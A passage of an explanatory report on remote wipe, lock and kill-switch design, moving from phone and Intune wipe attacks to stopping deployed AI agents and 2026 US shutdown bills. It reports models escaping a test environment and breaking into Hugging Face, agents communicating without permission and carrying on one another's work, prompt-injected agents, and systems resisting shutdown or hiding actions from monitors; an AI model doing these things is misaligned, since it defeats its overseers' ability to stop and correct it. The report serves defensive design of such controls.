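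Wiping the victim's phone also stopped message alerts, so the victim took longer to notice that the attackers were using their account on KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app. The victim was still logged in on a computer that the attackers controlled, and they used the account to send the victim's contacts malware disguised as a stress-relief program. One of the accounts they used belonged to a counsellor who supports young defectors from North Korea, and they sent the file to a defector student.

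Google had two safeguards, but both relied on passwords the attackers had already stolen. It requires the account password again before it erases a device, so the attackers entered it a second time. It also emails security alerts, but the attackers had the password to the victim's recovery email at Naver, a Korean internet company, where they deleted the alerts and emptied the trash folder.

A message authentication code and a counter probably wouldn't have helped, because these were new commands from the owner's own account.

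### The Stryker wipe

On 11 March 2026 attackers apparently used Microsoft Intune to wipe tens of thousands of devices at Stryker, an American company with about 56,000 employees that makes surgical equipment and hospital beds. Stryker managed its employees' devices with Intune, which lets administrators enforce security settings and erase devices from a web page.

Krebs on Security (2026) reported that day, citing an anonymous source, that the attackers had used Intune. People on Reddit who claimed to work for Stryker also said they had been told to uninstall it urgently. A week later, CISA (2026) responded to the attack by urging organisations to secure Intune and similar software, which makes the source's account much more credible.

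Paganini (2026), in *Attack on Stryker’s Microsoft environment wiped employee devices without malware*, passes on further details from the security news site BleepingComputer. The attackers took over an administrator's account and created a new one with the highest level of access. They sent the wipe commands between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC, which was 1:00 to 4:00 a.m. at the company's headquarters in Michigan.

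Estimates of the number of devices differ widely. Handala, the Iran-linked group that claimed responsibility, said it had erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices. It had good reason to exaggerate. It also said it had forced Stryker's offices in 79 countries to close, but Stryker reported on its website that it has employees in 61 countries.

The lower figure, nearly 80,000 devices, comes from BleepingComputer, which attributed it to a source familiar with the attack. Paganini and TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* both repeat the figure and credit BleepingComputer, so all three reports depend on one anonymous source.

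Stryker's chief executive, Kevin Lobo, gave a third figure on an earnings call on 30 April. He mentioned 40,000 wiped laptops, as well as other computers and people's phones, which he didn't count (*Q1 2026 · Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). This is compatible with a total of about 80,000, and it comes from a named person with access to the company's records.

Early reports stressed that the attackers had used no malware, and Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) at first said much the same. On 23 March the company corrected itself, saying investigators had found a malicious file that the attackers used to run commands and hide their activity, but that couldn't spread to other systems. The attackers may still have needed only Intune's ordinary functions to wipe the devices.

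### What the Stryker wipe cost

Some employees had connected their own phones to the company's systems. The Irish Examiner, quoted by Krebs on Security, reported an employee's claim that "anyone with Microsoft Outlook on their personal phones had their devices wiped." Zero Day's *Iranian Hacktivists Strike Medical Device Maker Stryker in "Severe" Attack* describes an unconfirmed Reddit post by someone who said they worked for the company in Australia. The poster reported losing all the personal data on their connected devices and being unable to log in to many of their accounts, because the phone had supplied the login codes.

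An employer has good reason to erase its own files from an employee's phone, but rarely the employee's photographs. If the software had been limited to erasing work data on personal phones, the same attack would have done those employees much less harm.

The company's own losses were large but are hard to measure. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker said some surgeries using patient-specific implants had to be postponed. According to Lobo, the company couldn't make products for almost three weeks. Whooley (2026) reports in *Stryker operations fully restored after cyberattack* that the company told the US financial regulator on 9 April that it was fully operational again and that the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results.

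An analyst quoted by MedTech Dive calculated that organic sales in that quarter (sales excluding effects such as acquisitions) were about $317 million below what analysts had expected. This is a poor estimate of the final loss, because the company expected to make most of the missing sales later in the year and kept its annual forecast, though Lobo said it had lost some urgent cases for good. The attack also disrupted more than the erased devices, so the wipe may not account for the whole shortfall.

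### Locked out with the data intact

An owner can also lose control of a device without losing any data, most simply by forgetting a PIN or password. Some of the antivirus apps that Simon and Anderson studied asked for a PIN before they could be removed, to stop a thief from removing them. An owner who had forgotten her PIN could be locked out when she tried to remove the app herself. The researchers thought the PIN screen should explain how to reset the PIN.

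A lock is reversible only if the owner can still unlock the phone. If an owner forgets the passcode and can only get back in with a factory reset, as happened to some Firefox OS users, the owner loses as much as in a wipe.

A limit on password guesses can also keep the owner out of her account. Simon and Anderson warned that a thief could trigger the limit before stealing her phone. When she then tried to log in to lock or wipe it, the website would block her or make her wait. McAfee's website, for example, required a password reset after five wrong attempts. An owner who read her email only on the stolen phone would have had trouble getting the reset link.

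The thief would have to choose his victim in advance and know her username. Someone who wanted to keep an AI agent running could use the same trick, locking the owner's account before interfering with the agent.

A website can reduce this risk by blocking only the computer that sends the wrong guesses. But an attacker who spreads guesses over many computers may escape the limit. A stop command with a long authentication tag largely avoids the problem, because the device doesn't need a strict limit on guesses.

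An attacker may also lock a device for ransom. Simon and Anderson noted that someone who got into an owner's anti-theft account could do this to her phone. *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage* (Topping, 2026) describes a larger case from 2023, in which an engineer locked the industrial-gas company's administrators out of its network and the company received a demand for $750,000. The engineer was later sentenced to 32 months in prison.

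The engineer was an insider, so stronger checks against outsiders might have made little difference. A rule that no administrator could single-handedly remove the others' access would have been a more direct protection.

### Delay and confirmation

After the KONNI attacks, Genians recommended that phones receiving a wipe command first lock the screen, alert the owner and wait briefly, instead of erasing data immediately. Before erasing anything, the system would check that the request came from the real owner, for example with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN.

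This might well have saved the KONNI victim's data. The attackers acted when the victim was out, presumably with the phone, so the victim had a good chance of seeing an alert on its screen. A fingerprint check would also have required the victim's fingerprint, which the attackers hadn't stolen.

The same procedure works badly after a real theft. The thief sees the alert, and the owner can't put her finger on the sensor. She could confirm the wipe on another device, but only if it was already set up for this. If she could use any borrowed device with only a password, an attacker who had stolen the password could confirm the wipe too.

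The designers also have to decide what the phone does if nobody responds to the alert. If it waits for confirmation, a thief can prevent the wipe by ignoring the alert. If it erases itself unless someone cancels with the PIN, a thief can stop the wipe only by entering the PIN or disabling the phone in time. An owner who still has her phone can cancel a false wipe if she sees the alert.

Letting the owner cancel a wipe during a delay seems the better arrangement for a stolen phone, but it offers little protection at night. At Stryker, most of the American employees were probably asleep when the wipes began, and a ten-minute delay would have ended before they woke up. An eight-hour delay would have given them a chance to cancel, but it would also give a thief that long to get past the lock or let the battery run out.

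Even a ten-minute delay may be too long for a command to stop an AI agent, so a delay is better suited to erasing an agent's data than to pausing the agent.

### A second administrator's approval

CISA recommends that organisations require a second administrator's approval before anyone can wipe devices or take other high-impact actions. Under this rule, an attacker with only one stolen account can't carry out these actions.

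The rule has a gap because the software only checks that a second account has approved the action, and the Stryker attackers created an account of their own. If they could also have made it an approver, they could have approved their own wipes. CISA advises organisations to require approval for changes to administrators' roles as well, which should make this harder. The approvers also need to protect their accounts separately, because two accounts with passwords stored on the same computer give little more protection than one.

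Approval takes time. An administrator who wants to wipe a stolen laptop at two in the morning has to wake a colleague, who then has to understand the request well enough to judge it. In a busy office, the second person may approve every request, which removes most of the protection but still delays the wipe.

CISA's other recommendations interfere less with an urgent command. One is to sign in with methods that a fake website can't capture, such as a physical security key. Another is to limit what each administrator can do and to which devices. If each account can erase the laptops in only one office, an attacker has to steal many accounts to erase the laptops in every office.

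A limit on the number of wipes would also be a small burden. If BleepingComputer's figures are right, the attackers erased about 440 devices a minute for three hours. With a limit of 50 an hour, they could have erased only 150 in total. An honest administrator might need to wipe a few lost laptops in a day. An organisation that had to erase everything would need a way to lift the limit, and lifting it should require a second person.

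### Locking first and recovering afterwards

If a lock is reliable, the owner can lock her phone on mere suspicion and decide about the wipe later. But waiting gives the thief more time, and he may get past the lock or switch off the phone before she sends the wipe command. Waiting was therefore riskier with the weak locks in the Cambridge study than it is with a well-protected modern phone.

A lock can also become harmful if an attacker keeps repeating it, as the KONNI attackers did with the wipe. If an attacker pauses an AI agent every time it resumes work, the agent may get nothing done all day. Its owner therefore needs a way to revoke the attacker's access, as well as a button to restart the agent.

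The owner also needs a recovery route that doesn't depend on the device or account she has lost. The attackers already controlled the KONNI victim's recovery email, and the Australian employee's login codes were on an erased phone.

The only way to find out whether recovery works is to try it. A phone owner could leave her phone in a drawer, borrow another device and see whether she can sign in and retrieve her photographs. An organisation could erase a few spare laptops and time how long they take to restore. It could also check whether its administrators can get back in after someone has disabled their usual accounts.

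These tests take time. The recovery route also needs protection, because an attacker can use it too. Backup codes in a locked cabinet are safer than a helpdesk that resets passwords for anyone who sounds convincing, but they are harder to reach at night or from another city.

### When approval is worth its cost

An organisation can compare the cost of false stops with the cost of missed ones:

yearly loss = a × F + n × m × M

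Here a is the chance of a false stop in a year, and F is the cost of one. The organisation needs to stop something n times a year, m is the chance that it misses a given stop, and M is the cost of each miss.

The following numbers are invented. The organisation needs a stop once every two years, so n is 0.5, and a missed stop costs $200,000. If one administrator can give the command alone, the chance of a false stop is 2% a year and the chance of missing a real one is 5%. Requiring a second approver reduces the chance of a false stop to 0.1% a year, because an attacker needs two accounts. But the approver is sometimes asleep or unreachable, so the chance of missing a real stop rises to 15%.

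Suppose first that the command is a wipe, and that a false one costs $2 million:

- With one administrator, the yearly loss is 0.02 × $2,000,000 + 0.5 × 0.05 × $200,000 = $45,000.
- With a second approver, it is 0.001 × $2,000,000 + 0.5 × 0.15 × $200,000 = $17,000.

Now suppose that the command only pauses the system, and that a false pause costs $50,000. The missed stops cost the same as before, but preventing false ones saves much less:

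| Command | Cost of a false stop | Yearly loss with one administrator | Yearly loss with a second approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe | $2,000,000 | $45,000 | $17,000 |
| Pause | $50,000 | $6,000 | $15,050 |

Requiring a second approver saves $28,000 a year on the wipe but adds $9,050 to the cost of the pause. Two-person approval therefore suits irreversible actions, where a mistake is expensive and a short wait usually matters less, but one person should be able to order a pause.

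With these numbers, requiring a second approver saves money if a false stop costs more than about $526,000 ($10,000 ÷ 0.019). The requirement adds $10,000 a year in losses from missed stops and reduces the chance of a false stop by 1.9 percentage points.

Good backups can make one administrator a better choice than two. If the organisation could restore its devices so quickly that a false wipe cost only $400,000, the yearly loss would be $13,000 with one administrator and $15,400 with two. Spending on recovery might then do more good than adding a second approver. But Stryker went three weeks without production, which suggests that few large companies should assume they can recover so cheaply.

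Making the approver easier to reach helps, but not enough to justify requiring approval for a pause. If an approver were on call day and night and the chance of missing a real stop were only 6%, a pause would cost $6,050 a year with approval and $6,000 without it. A wipe with approval would cost $8,000 a year, down from $17,000 when the approver is often unavailable.

The least certain number is a, the chance of a false stop. Few organisations have suffered enough false wipes to estimate it from experience, and attackers may be more likely to target a company if they learn it has a powerful wipe function. The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $40,000. A small company that couldn't survive a $2 million loss should be willing to pay more than $40,000 to avoid that risk.

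An organisation can also use both commands. Suppose one administrator can pause the system, but a wipe requires two. If a successful pause prevents nine-tenths of the harm, missing the later wipe costs $20,000 instead of $200,000. The pause still costs $6,000 a year, and the wipe adds $2,000 for false wipes and $1,500 for missed ones, for a total of $9,500. This is less than the $17,000 for a wipe with approval and no pause, because the first administrator can pause the system without waiting for the second.

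## How deployed AI agents are stopped, and how they differ from phones

One person can pause an AI agent quickly only if someone has already decided what the command will switch off. An agent needs a computer, a network connection, a model to choose its next step and accounts to act through, and losing any of these can interrupt it.

Feldgoise and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology call the places where someone can step in "intervention levels". The levels run from the hardware under an AI system to the software and networks it acts through. Each has one or more "intervention owners", the people with the technical means to stop the agent, who may be neither its owner nor its developer. For example, a shop might run a customer-service agent on rented servers, using another company's model. The shop can delete the agent's program, but only the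 server company can cut the power, and only the model's developer can withdraw the model from everyone.

A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. On a network, for example, an intervention owner can block one internet address or break the connections between many addresses. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, blocking his address or restricting his access may be enough. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require intervention owners to coordinate several broad stops at once.

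Before officials order a shutdown, Feldgoise and colleagues want them to determine where the incident is coming from, which mechanism would end it with the least disruption, who controls that mechanism and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked. The owner of a stolen phone can skip most of this because she knows which device to lock and has only a few commands to choose from.

Most of the work on hardware controls remains to be done. Axios describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation. The chip itself would enforce this, so the agent's own software couldn't ignore it. Versions of the technology exist, but the think tank says that they need hardening against sophisticated attacks and that countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

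### What the commercial kill switches cut off

MuleSoft advertises its Agent Kill Switch with the example of an agent that gets stuck calling its tools in a loop on a Saturday afternoon, running up costs. The company says that on most platforms, an operator can only shut down the whole runtime, the software environment that the agent shares with others. That takes several minutes and also stops the agents that are working properly. With the kill switch, the operator can stop a single request, a session, one agent or everything in a company's account.

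MuleSoft's agents reach their models through intermediary programs called model proxies. Once an operator stops an agent, every proxy rejects its traffic and neighbouring agents reject its requests. According to MuleSoft, the agent also can't get through by retrying automatically or switching to a different proxy. Axios reports that stopping an agent also blocks the credentials it needs for its work.

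A single "Restore" command returns the agent to its exact state before the stop. MuleSoft argues that operators should therefore act on suspicion alone, since a mistaken stop causes a few seconds of downtime instead of a weekend of repairs. This seems fair for an agent that files invoices, but too optimistic for one halfway through a purchase when the price changes.

Restoring an agent's exact state could also restore the problem that led to the stop. MuleSoft's other example is an agent that has fallen for a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. If those instructions are still in the agent's saved conversation, "Restore" presumably brings them back, so the operator would have to remove them first. MuleSoft recommends practising a stop and a restore on an agent that isn't doing real work, and the operator could use that practice run to check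 whether such instructions come back.

The security company CrowdStrike launched its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026 as part of Falcon Guardian. According to EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026), the switch cuts an agent off from its models through a gateway, either CrowdStrike's own or another company's. The models keep running for everyone else.

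Subin's (2026) CNBC report, *CrowdStrike launches AI kill switch that it says can stop internal agents*, describes a broader tool, designed to stop agents, prevent them from relaunching and cut off their access to the company's network. The narrower account probably describes what customers had at launch. CrowdStrike (2026) itself describes control over model access and a foundation for wider containment. EconoTimes reports that the ability to end an agent's process on a computer is planned but has no release date.

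An agent without a model can't choose a new step, but a program it has already started may keep running. A company's gateway also blocks only the traffic that passes through it, so it can't cut off an agent that an employee has installed privately and connected directly to a model.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's procedure starts with an automated alarm. The company expanded its monitoring after July 2026, when its models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

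OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes an alarm system in which detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. The detectors pass anything worrying to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. If the model has probably violated a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

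Unresolved doubt leads to a pause, so the responders don't have to prove that anything is wrong. This is a sensible default for a research laboratory, because pausing a test wastes time and computing power but rarely harms anyone outside, while missing a real break-in can harm another company.

The 30 minutes start with the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of its monitoring system first detecting concerning activity. Up to an hour may therefore pass between detection and the pause. In its guidance on AI incidents, Microsoft similarly recommends that an organisation be able to take at least one containment action within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to find the cause.

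OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) states an end goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". Such a shutdown would not wait for a person to send a command, so there would be no sender to authenticate. A phone that locks itself when snatched works in much the same way. An attacker could still cause a false stop by making a well-behaved agent look dangerous.

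OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power used by the activity being monitored, an increase that few owners of a personal agent would accept. The company designed the procedure for its own work. It covers training and evaluation runs in which sufficiently capable models use tools, and all tool use by Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI doesn't present it as a way for customers to stop their own agents.

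### Who gives the order and what confirms it

MuleSoft lets an "operator" stop an agent, and CrowdStrike lets the customer's security team do it. CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, told CNBC that a person has to decide both to cut an agent off and to let it back in. At OpenAI, the teams that receive the page make the decision.

Working out who has the authority to stop an AI agent can be harder than building the switch. OpenAI admits that in late May one of its teams saw models communicating without permission, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't realise how significant this was. The company says it is now setting clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

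None of the three companies' announcements explains how the system checks who is giving the order. Presumably that person signs in with a work account. An attacker who stole such an account might be able to stop a company's agents, much as attackers apparently used Intune to wipe Stryker's devices. A second approver would be most useful for MuleSoft's broadest setting, which carries the greatest risk because it stops everything in the company's account.

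MuleSoft is the most specific about what happens after a stop. Its switch records who intervened, when, how widely, and what the stop affected. The records form a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry would break the chain. The record is good evidence of what the operator ordered, and the proxies could also confirm that they are refusing the agent's requests. But neither the record nor a refusal at the proxy proves that every program the agent started has ended.

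### What the owner still controls

The owner of a stolen phone can only send it a command and hope that its software carries it out. When an agent misbehaves, its owner usually still has the computer it runs on and the accounts it uses. She can end its processes, change its passwords or cancel its payment card, none of which requires the agent to receive a message. Yue eventually stopped OpenClaw this way, at the keyboard.

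A company that runs agents on its own servers can do all of this, while someone who subscribes to an agent on a vendor's servers may only be able to withdraw its access to her email and other accounts. She also needs to have given the agent its own credentials, so that she can cut it off and keep working. CrowdStrike (2026) noted in a September announcement that agents often have the full permissions of the people they serve. If an agent uses its owner's password, changing that password may log her out of her other devices when she needs them.

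### What an agent leaves behind

Unlike a phone, an agent may run in more than one place. Axios points out that a company can turn off individual servers, but powerful AI systems run across many machines, so there is "no single plug to pull". Even a modest agent can start processes that continue without it.

Suppose an agent is tidying a company's records. At 10:00 it starts a script that deletes duplicate files. It also schedules an email to customers for noon and orders replacement parts through a supplier's agent. A second copy of the agent is working on another computer. At 10:05 an operator blocks the first agent's access to its model.

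| What is still under way | Does the block stop it? | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The deletion script | No | Ending the script, or withdrawing its access to the files |
| The email scheduled for noon | No | Cancelling it in the mail service |
| The order for parts | No | Contacting the supplier |
| The second copy of the agent | Only if the block covers both copies | Blocking that copy as well |

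Withdrawing the agent's credentials would probably stop the script, but not the email if the mail service has already accepted it. Some services also accept an existing login until it expires, so a withdrawn credential may keep working for a while.

The operator therefore needs a list of everything the agent has started. Software outside the agent has to keep that list, because a faulty agent may get it wrong. Delegated work is the hardest to trace. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that OpenAI had assigned to separate tasks shared their discoveries and continued one another's work, so stopping one agent would not have ended the work.

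The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced in Congress in September, would address part of this problem. The bill would have NIST develop standards for controlling AI agents (McEachran, 2026, *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*). Operators can't stop agents they don't know about, and Representative Josh Gottheimer, who supports the bill, complained that nobody can see the agents running in American networks or verify who built them.

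### Whether a text is fast enough

An agent can finish a harmful task before a text message arrives, but how much the message's travel time matters depends on how long the sender takes to decide to send it. If a company takes 30 minutes to decide whether an alarm is real, another minute for the text to arrive makes little difference. Someone who is watching an agent empty her inbox has already decided to stop it, so that minute may be most of the delay.

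Limits set in advance can reduce the damage in both cases. If the mail service lets the agent delete only 100 messages an hour and a stop command arrives ten minutes late, the agent can delete at most 100 messages during the delay, or 200 if a new hourly count starts in that time. Such limits are less necessary for phones, because a good lock protects everything on the phone at once.

A personal agent that can read and send its owner's text messages shares the very channel that was supposed to be separate from it.

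### How independent a text message would be

Text messages still have advantages. An owner can send one from almost any phone, without an app or a data connection. She also doesn't have to sign in, which would help if an attacker had disabled her account, as happened to the administrators at Messer. A text may also get through when an internet or cloud failure has taken down the web page with the stop button.

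OpenClaw and Hermes receive texts through Twilio, a cloud gateway, so a text still needs the internet to reach the agent after it leaves the phone network. An owner could avoid this by attaching a modem with its own SIM to a small separate computer, which could end the agent's processes or cut the power to its machine.

The table compares both arrangements with an ordinary web page for stopping the agent, assuming the text arrives and the command is genuine.

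| What has failed | Web page | Text through a cloud gateway | Text to a modem beside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's data connection | Fails | Works | Works |
| The owner's work account | Fails | Works, if the gateway doesn't check that account | Works |
| The cloud service that hosts the web page | Fails | Works, if the gateway runs somewhere else | Works |
| The internet connection where the agent runs | Fails | Fails | Works |
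| The mobile network | Works over a wired connection | Fails | Fails |

A cloud gateway loses most of the advantages at the receiver's end, though it keeps those at the sender's. This loss may matter less if the agent's model also runs in the cloud, because the agent can't reach the model without an internet connection. But a deletion script running on the agent's own computer would continue, and only the modem could stop it.

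An owner can use both a web page and a text, and two routes that fail for different reasons are better than either alone. As an invented example, suppose the web page is unavailable 1% of the time and 5% of texts fail. If the failures are independent, both routes fail together 0.05% of the time. But if a third of the web page's failures come from a cloud outage that also takes down the text gateway, both fail together about 0.37% of the time, roughly seven times as often. An organisation should find out which cloud company its gateway uses before paying for a text channel.

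The modem has drawbacks too. A customer who rents a cloud server can't plug a modem into it. She could keep one in her office and have it pass the command to the server, but that step would still depend on the internet. Signals can be weak in a server room, and somebody has to keep paying for the SIM and test it regularly. A second route also gives an attacker a new way to cause a false stop, so its commands need checks at least as strong as those on the web page.

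### Who could order a shutdown under the 2026 proposals

So far, the order to stop an agent has come from its owner or a company's employee. Several American proposals would also let the government give that order.

On 18 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to draft new AI safety rules. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that he was reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, including a kill switch. The order began a consultation. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) named four advisers and listed a required emergency shutoff among the ideas they would consider.

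According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. A CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), explains that the state would use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Developers of large systems would also have to show that they can shut those systems down.

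The state doesn't yet have the power these recommendations describe. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work quickly with them to put "real shutdown authority into law".

In Congress, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). Under the text on Lieu's website, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to stop running a model, suspend particular users or shut the system down, in proportion to the incident. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

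The bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and it applies only to companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. It therefore leaves out most businesses that run agents for their own use. OpenClaw is free, so it would presumably fall outside the bill, but the company that supplies its model might be covered.

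An order requires a "covered incident". This can be unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It can also be a system interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitoring mechanism, even if nobody is harmed.

Neither plan seems likely to produce a fast stop. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. California's advisers want to shorten the state's deadline for critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours, still far longer than the three minutes in which Yue sent her orders. Officials may hear of an emergency sooner from the news or from victims, but a government order is better suited to making an unwilling company act than to stopping an agent that is already deleting files.

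In Congress, the Republican Tom Kean Jr introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on 24 September, McEachran reports, and Kean's office describes it as kill-switch legislation. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still listed both his bill and Senate bill 5417 among the recent proposals to require such switches. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

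### Checking a government's order

Lieu's bill requires the company to preserve the model and its activity data, tell users about the order where practicable, and confirm to the Secretary that it has carried the order out. The department must then verify this through an audit, activity data, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. That verification provides much stronger evidence than a phone's report that it is about to erase itself.

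A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to respond, and no response would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill sets no time limit on a shutdown and no procedure for restarting the system, so a mistaken order could last until the Secretary or a court reversed it.

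The bill has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine. A forged order could cause a false stop for every customer of a large AI company. Employees would have a reason to obey it quickly, because the fine for ignoring a real order could reach $20 million a day. The department could add a checking procedure when it writes the detailed rules the bill requires.

A phone call might be enough to check an order. The company and the department could exchange contact details in advance, and an employee who received an order could call the department back on the number on file. The bill requires companies to act "as soon as practicable", which should leave time for the call.
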